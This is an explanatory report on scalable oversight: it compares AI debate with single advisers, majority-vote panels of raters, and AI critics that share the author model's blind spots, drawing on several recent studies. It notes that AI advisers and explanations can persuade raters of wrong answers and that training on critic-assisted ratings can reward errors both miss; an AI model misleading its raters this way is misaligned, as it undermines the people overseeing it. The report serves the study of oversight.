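Accuracy started low by design, which left a lot of room for improvement. The researchers balanced people who held a true general belief about the technology with people who held a false one, and wrote the false statements to fit the false beliefs. The debate group also happened to start below 50%, so even random second answers would have raised its accuracy by about nine points on average.

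The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, which is reasonable evidence that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs. It is weaker evidence that debate made people good judges, because their final accuracy was 57.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 68% based on the 92 people implied by the published percentages. The group's nine-point lead over people with a single adviser could also be due to chance.

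*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that debate beats a single adviser. Its 68 participants judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with one adviser, and could question the AI in both. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. The difference between the two methods was not significant for the half of participants who had been skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19.

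Debate also improved calibration, but only to a modest level. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with one adviser. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25.

### A fairer comparison for debate

Both studies made the single adviser argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. A real model usually gives the answer it considers best and is often right. The figures from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. Their participants ended up with the right answer about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. For an adviser that is right a share q of the time:

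accuracy = q × 84% + (1 − q) × 37%

At q = 0.5, this gives about 60%. At q = 0.7, it gives 70%, the same as debate. If people responded to a more reliable adviser in the same way, an adviser that was right 90% of the time would beat debate by nine points. But they would still accept most of its wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult questions with GPT-3.5, which chose its own answers and was initially right 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Those participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more. The arguments did help when GPT-3.5's initial answer was wrong. Jain and colleagues' raters, by contrast, gained nothing from seeing two opposed assessments.

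The earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review also had mixed results. Short debates about reading passages didn't help in 2022, but debate beat a single adviser in later studies where the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adds that many errors with a single human adviser occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested AI judges and found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate therefore seems most useful when it gives judges information they lack.

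### Panels of raters

Voting improves accuracy if individual raters are right more than half the time and make different mistakes. For three independent raters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

p²(3 − 2p)

If three raters each had the final accuracy of 57.6% reported by Carro and colleagues, their majority vote would be right 61% of the time. At the initial accuracy of 41.3%, it would be right only 37% of the time, so voting can't replace the information that raters need.

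Real raters share many of their mistakes. If five independent raters were each right 75.1% of the time on every sentence, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Jain and colleagues had slightly more than five ratings per sentence on average, but the majority was right only 80.6% of the time, probably because some sentences were hard for nearly everyone.

Weighting votes by confidence gives more influence to people who are surer of their answer. This helps only if more confident answers are more often correct, as they were to some extent after Carro and colleagues' debates. The benefit was small, and the published percentages imply a net gain of two correct group decisions out of 72.

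Discussion among participants didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% after reading a debate and 62.2% after also talking it over. Discussion can also lead judges to abandon correct answers. When Carro and colleagues used three copies of one AI model as judges, a copy that was alone in being right gave up its answer 25.8% of the time, while one that was alone in being wrong corrected itself 17.7% of the time. Human groups may behave differently, but collecting raters' verdicts before they talk takes no extra work.

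### When the assistant shares the author's errors

An AI critic adds little if it misses the same errors as the rater. Suppose raters accept 40% of wrong outputs, and a critic correctly flags 70% of all wrong outputs. If raters believe every correct flag and the critic's misses are unrelated to theirs, their false positive rate falls from 40% to 12% (0.4 × 0.3). But if the critic misses only errors that raters would also miss, the rate falls only to 30%. The critic flags 70% of wrong outputs in both cases, so a developer can't tell them apart from that figure alone.

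A critic built from the same model as the author may be especially likely to share its errors. Litvak's results suggest that using several different models helps, since together they caught 22 more errors than the best one alone. Combining models didn't help with the seven omissions.

AI critiques are meant to help raters because checking a reported flaw should be easier than finding it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) offers some support for this from AI judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched those of a much stronger model 95% of the time. But the test had no human raters, and an AI assistant can also be convincing when it is wrong. People in Jain and colleagues' experiment did worse when they saw the AI's reasoning for a wrong verdict.

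Training a model on ratings from people who use a particular critic could make this problem worse, because it rewards the model for errors that both the people and the critic miss. OpenAI didn't test whether training with CriticGPT's help produced better models, and warned that critics could introduce consistent biases. Tests of assisted raters therefore need to include errors that the assistant misses.

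### Which help suits which problem?

The lawyers' preference for longer answers suggests that if style is misleading raters, switching from scores to comparisons won't solve the problem. Developers can have raters compare outputs of similar length and format, and ask them about accuracy separately from presentation. A word limit for each side, as in Carro and colleagues' debates, also keeps one argument from winning just because it is longer.

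Raters who lack knowledge need evidence they can understand. Quoted sources are the safest form of AI help in Jain and colleagues' results, and debate may help if the debaters know more than the rater. If the evidence takes training to interpret, an expert rater is a better choice.

Precise citations and narrow questions let raters check more in limited time. Developers can also assign raters the cases where the AI is unsure, provided that its confidence has been shown to predict its accuracy. Raters still need to check some of the AI's confident verdicts, because errors in those verdicts would otherwise go uncorrected.

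Text that raters can't follow is the hardest case. Without a formal checker, raters may have to rely on an AI's explanation, which can be clear but wrong about what the output does. None of these experiments tested whether people notice such errors, so a developer would have to check the explanations against outputs that specialists have already worked through.
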